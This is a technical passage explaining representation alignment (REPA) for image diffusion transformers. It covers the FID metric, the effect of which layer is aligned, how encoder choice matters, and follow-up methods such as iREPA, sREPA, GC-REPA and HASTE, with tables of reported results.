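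The network is a transformer much like the vision transformers described earlier. It cuts the grid into 256 patches and processes one hidden state per patch. It also takes the noise level and a class label, such as "red panda", as inputs. SiT-L/2 has 24 layers and 458 million parameters, and SiT-XL/2 has 28 layers and 675 million. DiT, an older model, has the same architecture but uses a different noising formula.

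The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers pass 50,000 generated images and a set of real ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and summarize each set of feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. With subscripts r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID compares whole distributions, so a model that generates flawless dogs in only three poses scores badly. FID also depends mostly on content that a recognition network detects, because its features come from Inception-v3, a classifier.

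The usual teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Its features make it easy to tell objects apart, but it cannot generate images, and its training did not require it to keep every detail of colour and texture.

### Drift towards the encoder without any alignment

A network can remove noise from a picture of a dog more easily if it can tell that the picture shows a dog, so denoising should teach some recognition by itself. Yu and colleagues measured how much a SiT-XL/2 had learned to recognize after 7 million training steps with no teacher. They used linear probes to classify ImageNet images from the network's hidden states. The probes' accuracy rose up to layer 20, then fell quickly. Even at its peak, it was far below that of probes on DINOv2.

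CKNNA measures how far two networks' nearest neighbours overlap for the same images. With k = 10 and 10,000 images, SiT's CKNNA score with DINOv2 was higher than that of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, but lower than that of MoCov3, an encoder trained to tell images apart. SiT's score rose slowly with model size and training, and after 7 million steps it was still below MoCov3's. DiT showed the same pattern.

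Yu and colleagues concluded that learning a good representation is a main bottleneck in diffusion training. On this view, the generator spends millions of training steps approaching a representation that a freely available encoder already has. The measurements alone don't establish this, since better features could be a by-product of better denoising. Supplying the features from an external encoder tests the claim more directly.

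### REPA step by step

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen encoder reads the clean image and returns one vector for each of the 256 patches.
2. The autoencoder compresses the same image, and the training code mixes it with noise at a random level t.
3. The diffusion transformer processes the noisy version, and REPA takes its hidden states after layer 8 (layer 4 in the smallest model, which has 12).
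4. A projector, here a three-layer network, maps each hidden state to the encoder's width.
5. The alignment loss compares the projected hidden states with the encoder's vectors, patch by patch.

Write hₙ for the hidden state of patch n, eₙ for the encoder's vector, P for the projector and N for the number of patches. Then

L_REPA = −(1/N) Σₙ cos(P(hₙ), eₙ)

total loss = L_velocity + λ L_REPA, with λ = 0.5

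This is the cosine form of point-wise matching, without the constant. The layers after the eighth learn only from the task loss. Generating an image takes the same compute as before, because it uses neither the encoder nor the projector.

The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives a noisy one, so the student has to infer what the clean image contains. When t is near 1, it has little information besides the class label. The alignment loss is therefore also an extra prediction task, as it is at the masked positions in Peng and colleagues' diffusion language models, and part of the benefit may come from that.

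With a nonlinear projector, a low alignment loss does not by itself show that the student's geometry has changed. Yu and colleagues also measured the hidden states directly. CKNNA with DINOv2 was much higher after eight layers, and it improved at every noise level they tested. When they used MAE or MoCov3 as the teacher, CKNNA with that encoder rose too. The student therefore takes on some of its teacher's geometry, at least among near neighbours.

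The weight of the alignment loss, λ, made little difference between 0.25 and 1.0. For SiT-XL/2 after 400,000 steps, FID was 17.2 without alignment, 8.6 at λ = 0.25, 7.9 at 0.5, and 7.8 at both 0.75 and 1.0, so the smallest weight gave about nine-tenths of the largest improvement. With the language models, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw worse results above λ = 0.1. But the SiT sweep covers only a fourfold range, and 400,000 steps is early in training for such a model.

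### Much faster training, somewhat better final images

All the FIDs in this table come from models without guidance, a sampling technique explained below.

| Model | No alignment | With REPA |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 19.5 at 400K steps | 12.3 at 400K steps |
| SiT-B/2 | 33.0 at 400K steps | 24.4 at 400K steps |
| SiT-L/2 | 18.8 at 400K steps | 9.7 at 400K steps |
| SiT-XL/2 | 17.2 at 400K steps | 7.9 at 400K steps |
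| SiT-XL/2, long runs | 8.3 at 7M steps | 5.9 at 4M steps |

The best-known claim about REPA is that it speeds up training by more than 17.5 times. SiT-XL/2 reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps with REPA, compared with 8.3 after 7 million steps without it. Yu and colleagues trained at about 5.4 steps per second on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, 400,000 steps take 21 hours and 7 million take 15 days. For DiT-XL/2 the speed-up is about eightfold, since the model needed 850,000 steps with REPA to match the FID of 9.6 it reached after 7 million steps without it.

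At equal steps, larger students gain more. FID falls by 26% for SiT-B/2, 48% for SiT-L/2 and 54% for SiT-XL/2.

In practice people seldom sample from these models without classifier-free guidance. The model learns to denoise both with and without the class label, and at each sampling step it makes both predictions. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v_without + w (v_with − v_without)

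At w = 1 this is ordinary sampling. A larger w strengthens the label's influence, which makes each image more typical of its class but reduces variety. A modest increase improves FID substantially. For the aligned SiT-XL/2 at 4 million steps, raising w from 1 to 1.35 lowers FID from 5.9 to 1.80.

With guidance, the unaligned SiT-XL/2 reaches 2.06 after 1,400 passes through ImageNet (the same 7 million steps). The aligned model reaches 1.96 after 200 passes and 1.80 after 800. When both models use guidance, alignment therefore speeds up training about sevenfold and lowers the final score by 0.26, or 13%, compared with 29% without guidance. The effects of guidance and alignment probably overlap, since both make the content of an image more recognizable.

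Yu and colleagues got REPA's most quoted FID, 1.42, by applying guidance over only part of the noise range, and they chose that range and the guidance scale w by trying several values. They did not do the same for the unaligned SiT, so the drop in FID from 2.06 to 1.42 reflects both the alignment and the change in guidance.

Within these budgets, alignment improved the final result as well as speeding up training, since the unaligned model trained for longer and still did worse. However, all the runs kept a constant learning rate, so they don't show whether lowering it at the end would have narrowed the gap.

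A second score, sFID, uses earlier layers of Inception-v3 that are more sensitive to spatial layout. REPA hardly improves sFID, so the encoder's benefit shows up mainly in what the images depict. For SiT-L/2 at 400,000 steps, sFID was 5.29 without alignment and 5.34 with the cosine loss, while FID nearly halved. The finished SiT-XL/2 models, with and without REPA, both score 4.50 when sampled with guidance.

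Every encoder that Yu and colleagues tried lowered the FID of SiT-L/2, from 18.8 without a teacher to between 9.7 (DINOv2-B) and 12.5 (MAE). Encoder size made little difference across three DINOv2 models, which gave FIDs of 9.7, 10.0 and 9.8. The encoder also did not need to have seen ImageNet during its own training, since CLIP and SigLIP had not and gave 11.0 and 10.2. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) and *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) link the gain mainly to how features vary within an image.

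Yu and colleagues did not test an untrained encoder or shuffled targets, so part of the gain could come from having any consistent target at layer 8. The weakest trained encoder gives about 70% of the improvement that DINOv2-L gives. The remaining improvement varies with the encoder, which a generic regularizer would not explain.

### What it costs to align a deeper layer

The clearest evidence that alignment has a downside comes from applying the loss at different layers. Yu and colleagues trained SiT-L/2 for 400,000 steps with DINOv2-L as the teacher and changed only the aligned layer. They used a contrastive loss, but at layer 8 the cosine loss gave almost the same FID (9.9, compared with 10.0 for the contrastive loss).

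| Aligned layer (of 24) | FID | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | not reported |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 11.6 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

Moving the alignment loss from layer 8 to layer 16 makes the features better for recognition but the images worse, and about a quarter of REPA's gain disappears. The probe results need some caution because each probe reads the aligned layer, and deeper layers have had more processing. Even in the unaligned SiT-XL/2, probe accuracy rose with depth up to layer 20. So the table doesn't show that a closer match to DINOv2 harms the images, only that the layer with the highest probe accuracy is a poor guide to where the loss should go.

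Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need freedom to work on fine detail. This is plausible because the last layer has to output ε − z for each patch, which depends on the exact noise and colours. The encoder's vector for a patch is the same whatever noise the training code adds, so it contains no information about ε. A hidden state that held only the encoder's features would therefore not give the last layer enough information to compute its output.

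The aligned layer must therefore hold both a summary of the content and enough of the noisy input for later layers to complete the prediction. SiT has no skip connections from its early layers to its late ones, so both have to pass through the same vector. If the loss acts at layer 8, sixteen layers remain to combine them into a precise prediction, compared with only eight if it acts at layer 16. The task loss alone also moves the unaligned SiT-XL/2 away from recognizable features over its last eight layers.

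In *ORCA* (October 2026), Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues trained a 24-layer text-to-image model, DiT-L/2, on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They applied their alignment loss at different layers, up to the last, and scored the models on GenEval, which checks whether generated images contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt.

| Aligned layer (of 24) | FID | GenEval (higher is better) |
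|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.63 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 27.61 | 0.165 |
| 16 | 30.23 | 0.162 |
| 24 | 64.16 | 0.054 |

Hemmat and colleagues say the model aligned at the last layer collapsed. Their ranking of the layers agrees with the SiT-L/2 results, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to REPA, because their loss is much stricter than REPA's. It reduces DINOv2's features to their 64 main components and measures their squared error against a 64-dimensional projection of the hidden state. The prompt determines the projection, which can rotate the hidden state but can't stretch it, so the hidden state must contain the target at the right scale. In a run aligned at layer 8, those 64 dimensions came to hold about 80% of the hidden state's squared length. If something similar happens directly before the output, little of the hidden state is left for predicting noise.

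Each model in this comparison was trained once, for only 50,000 steps, and no unaligned model was measured at that step count. The unaligned DiT-L/2 reached 27.77 at 100,000 steps, so 64.16 is very likely worse than an unaligned model would score at 50,000. Oddly, the collapsed model also had the highest PickScore of the four, a score meant to predict which images people prefer. Hemmat and colleagues say PickScore mostly tracks surface appearance and barely varies across their experiments.

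If later layers have to be left free because detail must pass through the aligned layer, then giving detail another route should move the best layer to align deeper. A U-Net shrinks the image to a coarser grid in its middle layers and enlarges it again, and its skip connections provide such a route by carrying early layers' outputs directly to late ones. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *U-REPA*, rebuilt SiT as a 36-layer U-Net and trained it for 100,000 steps with alignment at different depths. With guidance, the best FID was 6.25, from aligning layer 18, the exact middle, compared with 9.35 at layer 8 and 13.10 at layer 32.

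The coarser grid could have caused this, because the FID jumps between layers 8 and 12 and again between 24 and 28, where the grid changes size. But when Tian and colleagues added skip connections to an ordinary SiT without shrinking the grid, the best layer also moved towards the middle. This supports the skip-connection explanation and means that layer 8 won't necessarily be the best choice in other architectures.

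### U-Nets, trainable autoencoders and raw pixels

U-REPA also had to resize features, because the middle of the U-Net has an 8 by 8 grid, with a quarter as many positions as DINOv2's features. Enlarging the projected U-Net features worked better than shrinking the encoder's (FID 5.72 against 5.99). U-REPA also added a relational term that matches the two networks' cosine similarities between pairs of vectors, which improved FID from 6.25 to 5.72. This term compares the vectors after the projector, so it constrains the U-Net's own geometry only indirectly.

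The U-REPA paper reports that its method converges ten times faster than REPA, with an unguided FID of 5.4 at 400,000 steps against 5.9 at 4 million. Much of this speedup comes from the architecture. At 400,000 steps and without alignment, the U-Net version of DiT-XL/2 reached an FID of 11.02, better than the 12.3 of an ordinary DiT-XL/2 with REPA. The U-Net version uses slightly less computation per step but has about 40% more parameters at this size. With guidance, the final FIDs are almost equal, at 1.41 after 400 epochs for U-REPA and 1.42 after 800 for REPA.

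Similarity to the encoder was again a poor guide to image quality. The U-Net makes better images than an ordinary SiT-L/2, even though its average cosine similarity with the encoder levelled off near 0.60 during training, while the SiT-L/2's climbed to about 0.63.

REPA-E, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains the autoencoder, which REPA keeps frozen. The denoising loss is unsuitable for training an autoencoder because the easiest way to reduce it is to make the compressed images so simple that they are trivial to denoise. REPA-E therefore blocks the denoising loss's gradient from reaching the autoencoder and lets the alignment loss's gradient through instead. The autoencoder then learns a compression from which the pretrained vision encoder's features are easier to predict.

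Alignment also helps when models are conditioned on captions instead of class labels. On MS-COCO with guidance, Yu and colleagues improved FID from 5.30 to 4.14. In tests by Hemmat and colleagues, the FID of an unaligned DiT-L/2 stayed between 24.0 and 24.7 from 150,000 to 400,000 steps, while REPA reached 20.05 at 400,000. The unaligned model had nearly stopped improving, so REPA seems to improve quality as well as training speed. The gain is proportionally much smaller than on ImageNet, though.

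By 2026 many researchers had also returned to diffusion on raw pixels. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, explain that an autoencoder discards fine texture and sharp edges, which the diffusion model can't restore afterwards. REPA helps in pixel space too, by very different amounts:

- *PixelDiT* (2025) reports an FID of 2.36 with REPA and 6.58 without it after 80 passes through ImageNet, and 1.97 against 4.33 after 160. The gap shrinks with training, but the unaligned model is still worse after 160 passes than the aligned one after 80.
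- *PixelU* (2026) reports a smaller improvement, from 30.88 to 26.86, with the best results at layer 6 and a λ of only 0.01.
- For JiT-B/16, a model that predicts clean pixels directly, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteREPA*, measured 35.1 with REPA and 42.0 without it after 100 passes.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether REPA reduces the image detail in the network's hidden states. They froze JiT models trained with and without REPA and trained small decoders to rebuild the image from those states. With REPA, the images were consistently harder to rebuild. The same test on a version of JiT that works on compressed images showed no such loss. They argue that a pixel model has to keep recognizable content and exact appearance in one set of features, whereas a model that works on compressed images leaves much of the exact appearance to its autoencoder.

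This is more direct evidence of a conflict than the depth results, because it measures what the aligned features have lost. Yet the same models generate better images with REPA, so in these runs the gain in content outweighed the loss of detail. That balance can change as training continues, and a later method, HASTE, switches alignment off partway through.

Tan and colleagues address this by giving each channel of the hidden state a weight between 0 and 1 for generation and one minus that weight for alignment, so that the two losses can use different channels. This lowered FID further, from 35.1 to 30.4. Their method also aligns several layers at once, so separating the channels may not account for all of the improvement.

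## Which part of the encoder's geometry helps image generation

An encoder's patch features contain at least two kinds of information, either of which could explain REPA's gains. The first is what the whole image shows, such as a red panda against the sky. Training with REPA may help the generator learn this. The second is the pattern of similarities among patches, in which patches on the panda have vectors close to one another and far from those of the sky. Learning this pattern may help the generator work out which parts of a noisy image belong together.

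Yu and colleagues favoured the first hypothesis. Among the encoders they tried, higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was associated with lower FID, and they concluded that more meaningful features make a better target. If they are right, the most accurate encoder should be the best choice.

### Accuracy and similarity patterns in 27 encoders

In December 2025 a team from Adobe, the Australian National University and New York University tested this in *What matters for Representation Alignment*. The team, which included one of REPA's authors, says in the acknowledgements that its original predictions were wrong. It used REPA to train 27 SiT-XL/2 generators for 100,000 steps, each with a different encoder as the teacher, then correlated the generators' FIDs with properties of the encoders.

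The absolute correlation between ImageNet accuracy and FID was only 0.26, so accuracy accounts for about 7% of the variation in FID. Even that depended on two outliers, MoCov3-L and MAE-L. Without them, more accurate encoders gave slightly worse images. Yu and colleagues' smaller set also included an MAE encoder, which had the worst FID and may have made accuracy look like a better guide than it is.

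The team then measured the pattern of similarities within each image in four ways. The simplest, local versus distant similarity (LDS), is

LDS = (average cosine similarity of near patches) − (average cosine similarity of far patches)

The distance between two patches is the number of steps between them along rows and columns. Pairs less than half the grid's height apart are near, and all other pairs are far.

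For example, a 4 by 4 grid of patches might show a panda in its left half and sky in its right half. Half the height is 2, so near patches are those that share an edge. If every panda patch has the vector (1, 0, 0) and every sky patch has (0, 1, 0), two patches that show the same thing have a similarity of 1, and any other two have a similarity of 0. Of the 24 near pairs, 20 show the same thing, so their average similarity is 0.83. Of the 96 far pairs, 36 show the same thing, so their average is 0.38. LDS is the near average minus the far average, about 0.46.

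Adding (0, 0, 1) to every patch, as a label for the whole image, raises the similarity between panda and sky patches from 0 to 0.5. The near average rises to 0.92 and the far average to 0.69, so LDS falls to 0.23. The label would make it easier to classify the image from any single patch with a linear probe, but it halves the contrast between patches.

The other three measures vary the same idea:

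| Property of the encoder | Size of correlation with FID |
|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (linear probe on patch features) | 0.26 |
| Near similarity minus far similarity (LDS) | 0.852 |
| How steeply similarity falls with distance | 0.847 |
| Similarity within an object minus similarity to patches outside it | 0.885 |
| Spread of an image's patch vectors around their average | 0.888 |

The results were similar for two smaller generators, where the pattern measures stayed above 0.82 and accuracy never exceeded 0.31. They also held with CMMD, a score that, unlike FID, doesn't use the Inception classifier.

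The last measure in the table has the highest correlation of the four, even though it ignores position. It measures how far an image's patch vectors spread around their average, and shuffling the patches would not change that. The team calls the useful property "spatial structure", but the correlations fit a simpler description equally well: a good target has patches that differ strongly from one another.

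Correlations across the 27 encoders are also weaker evidence than a sample of that size would normally provide, because many of the encoders belong to the same few families, and they differ in size, training data and objective all at once.

### Accurate encoders that make poor teachers

Particular encoders show how badly accuracy can mislead. The table gives FIDs for SiT-XL/2 after 100,000 steps, without guidance.

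| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | FID of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| PE-Spatial-G | 72.4% | 22.0 |
| DINOv2-B | 71.7% | 19.3 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | about 21 |
| SAM2-S | about 24% | 25.3 |

PE-Core-G has 1.88 billion parameters. PE-Spatial-B, which its developers derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for tasks that need detail at each position, has 80 million. PE-Spatial-B is 30 points less accurate than PE-Core-G but is a far better teacher. The large spatially tuned model, PE-Spatial-G, does about as well as PE-Spatial-B, so size doesn't explain the difference. PE-Spatial-G has an LDS of about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for PE-Core-G.

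SAM2-S comes from a system that outlines objects without naming them. It gives a much lower FID than PE-Core-G despite being almost 60 points less accurate, and about the same FID as WebSSL-1B. Its FID is still much higher than DINOv2-B's, so a lack of global information is not an advantage in itself.

*What matters for Representation Alignment* changed the target directly in one experiment. DINOv2 produces a summary vector for the whole image as well as a vector for each patch. The experiment multiplied the summary vector by a number α and added it to every patch vector. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, probe accuracy on the patches rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the generator's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This is better evidence than comparisons between encoders because the encoder and the images stayed the same.

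There are still two possible explanations. Teaching global information might be harmful in itself, or it might only keep the student from learning other information. When all the targets for an image point in nearly the same direction, the student can reach a low cosine loss by producing that direction for every patch, so the differences among patches contribute little to its training.

The team also tried two untrained targets: SIFT (1999), which describes how brightness changes around a point, and HOG (2005), which counts the directions of edges in small cells. Both improved the generator, though not as much as the best encoders. These features come close to the untrained-teacher control that the original REPA experiments lacked. HOG contains almost no knowledge of object categories such as pandas, so at least part of REPA's gain doesn't require such knowledge.

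Meaning may still matter for image generation, despite the evidence against ImageNet accuracy, which measures whether features identify one label for the whole picture. The contrast between a panda patch and a sky patch in DINOv2 also reflects what those patches depict, and DINOv2 remains a better teacher than SAM2.

### iREPA: two changes to the alignment step

If contrast among patches is what helps, strengthening it should improve REPA. A modified version, iREPA, does this with two changes that take fewer than four lines of code.

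The first change replaces the projector. REPA's projector is a three-layer network that processes each patch separately. It was flexible enough to produce some of the contrast in the encoder's features itself, and the team observed that the generator's hidden states ended up with less contrast than those features. iREPA instead uses a single convolution, which computes each output vector as a weighted sum over a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring patches. The team credits the improvement to the use of neighbours. However, the new projector is also linear and therefore less able to produce contrast itself, which could also explain the improvement. Separating the two explanations would require testing a linear projector that doesn't use neighbours.

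The second change removes much of what an image's patches have in common. For each channel of the encoder's features, it computes

new value = (value − γ × mean over patches) / (standard deviation over patches)

with γ between 0.6 and 0.8. In the panda example, subtracting the whole mean from the labelled patches would raise LDS from 0.23 to 0.92, because the panda and sky vectors would then point in opposite directions. The step deliberately gives up global information. The team found that the mean of an image's patches is itself a good basis for classifying the image.

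The table shows the effect of each change on the FID of SiT-XL/2 after 100,000 steps.

| | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-B | WebSSL-1B | PE-Core-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPA | 19.06 | 21.47 | 26.10 | 32.35 |
| With the convolution only | 18.52 | 17.76 | 21.17 | 24.97 |
| With the normalization only | 17.66 | 18.28 | 18.44 | 21.72 |
| With both (iREPA) | 16.96 | 16.26 | 16.66 | 18.19 |

The worst teachers gain the most from iREPA. The FID gap between the best and worst of these encoders is 13.3 points with REPA but only 1.9 with iREPA. With PE-Core-G as the teacher, normalization alone brings FID to 21.72, about the level its spatially tuned relatives reach with ordinary REPA. PE-Core-G's features must therefore have already contained a useful pattern of similarities, which the component shared by all patches obscured. This supports the crowding-out interpretation of the α experiment.

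SAM2-S has little global information to remove, so iREPA should help it less. As expected, its FID improves only from 25.32 to 24.52.

Most of iREPA's benefit is faster training. By 400,000 steps, it changes little for someone already using a good encoder. With DINOv2-B, it lowers FID by about 2 points at 100,000 steps but by only 0.24 at 400,000 (from 7.76 to 7.52), or 0.05 with guidance. The gain at 400,000 steps is larger with PE-Core-G, where FID falls from 10.4 to 7.78, or from 2.44 to 1.93 with guidance.

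### Matching the similarities directly

iREPA strengthens the pattern of similarities but still matches each patch's vector separately. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-Wise Matching*, added a loss on the pattern itself. Their method, structural REPA or sREPA, computes the cosine similarity between every two patches of an image, once for the encoder's vectors eᵢ and once for the generator's projected hidden states P(hᵢ), and penalizes the squared differences:

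L_structure = average over i ≠ j of [cos(P(hᵢ), P(hⱼ)) − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]²

This is relational matching within one image, with patches in place of inputs. Like U-REPA's relational term, it applies after the projector. It slows training by less than 2% at the usual image size.

For SiT-XL/2 without guidance, Xu and colleagues report these FIDs:

| | 400,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| REPA | 7.9 | 6.4 |
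| iREPA | 7.52 | 6.67 |
| sREPA | 7.17 | 6.15 |

At a million steps, iREPA is slightly behind ordinary REPA, another sign that it mainly speeds up early training. sREPA keeps a small lead over REPA. With guidance, after 200 passes through ImageNet, sREPA's FID is 1.91 and REPA's is 1.96.

A more informative test used the similarity loss without REPA's point-wise loss. On the small SiT-B/2 after 400,000 steps, FID was 33.0 with no alignment, 24.4 with REPA and 25.6 with the similarity loss alone. A variant that converts each patch's similarities to probabilities before comparing them reached 24.3. The similarity loss therefore gave 86% of REPA's improvement, and the variant gave all of it. This is quite striking evidence about the two hypotheses because both losses, like other relational losses, ignore rotation, so they give no direct information about which direction stands for "panda". Xu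 and colleagues present the result as a failure, since the new loss doesn't beat REPA by itself.

Using both losses works better than using either alone, and with tuned weights FID falls to 20.5. Xu and colleagues argue that the similarity loss leaves the directions of the features undetermined, and the point-wise loss fixes them. But part of the extra gain comes from larger loss weights. The tuned version gives the point-wise loss a weight of 1 and the similarity loss a weight of 2, while standard REPA uses 0.5. When they raised REPA's weight to 3, its FID at 400,000 steps fell from 24.4 to 21.6, which is 2.8 of the 3.9 points that separate sREPA from standard REPA. After a million steps, REPA at weight 3 reached 17.2 and sREPA reached 16.5, so explicitly matching similarities still helps, but less than the comparison with standard REPA suggests.

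The gains from sREPA and iREPA also overlap. On SiT-B/2, iREPA alone reaches 21.4 and sREPA alone reaches 20.5. Adding the similarity loss to iREPA brings it to 20.3, hardly better than sREPA alone. One would expect this if both methods mostly transfer the same pattern.

### Aligning the image-level and within-image parts separately

*Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) separates the hypotheses inside REPA's own loss. Scale each encoder vector to unit length, giving êₙ, and let ē be the average of these vectors over the N patches. This average is the image-level part, and what remains for each patch, êₙ − ē, is the within-image part. Do the same for the projected hidden states, with p̂ₙ for the unit vectors and p̄ for their average. The similarity that REPA maximizes then splits exactly in two:

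average of p̂ₙ · êₙ = p̄ · ē + average of (p̂ₙ − p̄) · (êₙ − ē)

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero. At a perfect match the total is 1. The image-level term contributes ‖ē‖², which averages 0.29 for DINOv2-B and 0.42 for CLIP-L, and the within-image term contributes the remaining 1 − ‖ē‖². The square root of that remainder is the spread of the patch vectors around their average, which predicted FID best across the 27 encoders. That correlation therefore means that encoders make better teachers when the within-image term makes up more of the target.

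The researchers trained SiT-B/2 for 50,000 steps with three random seeds, aligning both parts, one part or neither. They repeated the comparison with an extra input token containing the image-level part of the encoder's features for the clean image. There is no clean image when the trained model generates a new one, so a separate model with 96 million parameters samples a plausible token for the requested class.

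| Part that the loss aligns | FID without the token | FID with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 94.0 | 67.4 |
| Image-level only | about 84.3 | 66.0 |
| Within-image only | 73.9 | 47.6 |
| Both (REPA) | 77.7 | 47.0 |

Without the token, aligning the within-image part improves FID by 20.1 points, and aligning the image-level part improves it by 9.7. So the first hypothesis is partly right, but the second accounts for more of the gain. Aligning both parts makes FID almost 4 points worse than aligning the within-image part alone, which is consistent with iREPA's benefit from removing the image-level part.

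Part of the reason may be that the image-level target is often impossible to reach. At the highest noise levels, REPA's hidden states matched the image-level part no better than a guess based on the class label alone, because the noisy image doesn't contain the information needed to do better.

The token does put it there, and by itself it improves FID more than any form of alignment in the left-hand column. Global knowledge is clearly useful to a generator, but training the generator to predict it helps little. With the token present, image-level alignment lowered FID by only 1.4 points, even though it made the hidden states match the image-level part better than in any other model (0.94, where 1 is perfect).

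The two kinds of information also depend on each other. The researchers fitted linear maps to measure how well the hidden states encode the within-image part. The score was 0.315 with neither REPA nor the token, 0.325 with REPA, 0.330 with the token and 0.399 with both, so the joint gain is 3.4 times the sum of the separate gains. Presumably, a generator that already has the information that the picture shows a panda can more easily infer which noisy patches belong to the panda.

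These figures come from a small model early in training, when its images are still poor. The researchers report similar results for SiT-L/2 and for CLIP-L as the encoder. After 400,000 steps, the models still ranked in the same order by how well their hidden states encoded each part. The combined method, GC-REPA, also keeps its advantage in longer runs. After 400,000 steps, SiT-XL/2 with GC-REPA reaches an FID of 3.0 without guidance, against 7.9 for REPA, and 1.78 against 1.98 with guidance. Much of that gain comes from the token, though, which also reduces variety because the tokens the separate model draws vary less than those of real images.

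### Whether a closer match predicts better images

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) plots checkpoints from REPA training and shows that FID and CKNNA with DINOv2-B improved together. This suggests that a generator may produce better images when its geometry is closer to the encoder's.

Training time could produce this plot even if CKNNA and FID had no effect on each other. Later checkpoints have trained longer on denoising, which lowers FID, and longer under the alignment loss, which raises CKNNA. The step count, or anything else that grows during training, would correlate with FID in the same way. A fair test would compare generators trained for the same length of time.

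REPA discards its projector after training, although the projector's output matches the encoder better than any layer does. RECON, a method from Razavi and colleagues, keeps the projector. During generation, RECON averages the projector's output over all patches and gives the result to the later layers as one extra token. During training, it uses the encoder's own average instead, and only when the noise level t is below 0.5. After 400,000 steps, RECON lowers the FID of SiT-XL/2 from 7.83 to 3.25 and raises CKNNA in the later layers by 21% on average.

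This removes the difference in training time but introduces another, because the later layers now receive a summary of the encoder's features as input. That input would probably raise their similarity to the encoder whether or not that similarity improves the images. The summary is also an image-level average, as in GC-REPA, so the result fits the finding that global information works well as an input.

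Other comparisons at equal training time show that more recognizable features or a closer match to the encoder do not always produce better images. Yu and colleagues found that aligning a deeper layer made features more recognizable but images worse. A U-Net produced better images than an ordinary SiT while matching the encoder less closely. In the GC-REPA experiments, the model with the best image-level match had an FID of 66.0, while models with a much poorer match reached 47 (lower is better).

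CKNNA may also measure the wrong part of the geometry. It compares images with other images, usually using one vector per image, which mostly loses the pattern of similarities among an image's patches. A generator could learn that pattern much better with little change in its CKNNA.

Another objection is that the result may depend on the number of neighbours, k. Shi and colleagues showed that a related score, the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, depends on k relative to the number of inputs. With k fixed, a larger set of inputs puts the k nearest neighbours closer to each point, so the score compares the models at a finer scale, and models that agree at one scale can disagree at another.

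Their experiments used pretrained vision and language models, so applying the point to CKNNA in image generators is an inference, though a reasonable one. Yu and colleagues used k = 10 with 10,000 images. If such a sample covers ImageNet's thousand classes evenly, each class has ten images, and an image's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the rest of its class. CKNNA would then largely measure whether both networks group images by class, which is close to what probe accuracy measures. With k = 100, it would depend more on which classes lie near each other. The ranking of two generators might then change, or it might stay the same, as the rankings of scientific models mostly did in the study of matter representations. Computing CKNNA at several values of k requires only the saved checkpoints.

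## When alignment with an encoder stops helping

Yu and colleagues kept REPA's alignment loss on throughout training. In other settings, a shorter period worked better. Zhao and colleagues ended alignment a fifth of the way through a language model's training, and Subramaniam and colleagues removed a teacher after 150 steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, tested whether alignment also stops helping image generators partway through training.

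When SiT-XL/2 was trained with REPA, removing the alignment loss after 400,000 steps gave a lower FID than leaving it on, while removing it after 100,000 steps gave a higher one. So alignment with the encoder was still helping the student at 100,000 steps but had begun to hurt it by 400,000.

Their method, HASTE, switches alignment off at a fixed step, 250,000 for SiT-L/2 and SiT-XL/2 and 100,000 for SiT-B/2. Until then, it aligns attention maps as well as features. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the encoder's attention and the student's, and in the larger models it pairs DINOv2's last four layers with four layers in the first third of the student. The reasoning is that two networks can have similar features at each patch but attend to different parts of the image.

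### Gradients that come to oppose each other

To find out when alignment stops helping, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses push the weights of the student's eighth layer. Write g for the gradient of the denoising loss and a for the gradient of the alignment loss. A small step of size η that reduces the alignment loss changes the denoising loss by about

−η g · a

A step towards the encoder also improves denoising, at least locally, when the cosine between g and a is positive, and makes it worse when the cosine is negative.

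The table shows the range of cosines over five low noise levels (t between 0.02 and 0.10), where the input image is almost clean. Each measurement used 960 ImageNet images.

| Training steps | Lowest cosine | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| 200,000 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| 300,000 | −0.032 | −0.004 |
| 400,000 | −0.124 | 0.023 |
| 500,000 | −0.041 | 0.035 |
| 600,000 | −0.119 | 0.065 |
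| 4 million | −0.494 | −0.128 |

Wang and colleagues describe three stages: agreement up to about 200,000 steps, near independence up to 400,000, and conflict after that. Their measurements support the overall trend better than these exact boundaries. At 500,000 and 600,000 steps the cosines are still small and mixed in sign, and only the 4-million-step checkpoint shows clear opposition at every noise level. With HASTE's combined loss, the cosines for t up to 0.1 were negative at 250,000 steps and slightly positive at 270,000. A rule that stopped alignment at the first negative cosine would therefore depend a good deal on when the cosine is measured. Wang and colleagues suggest such a rule, but their main ImageNet results use fixed stopping points.

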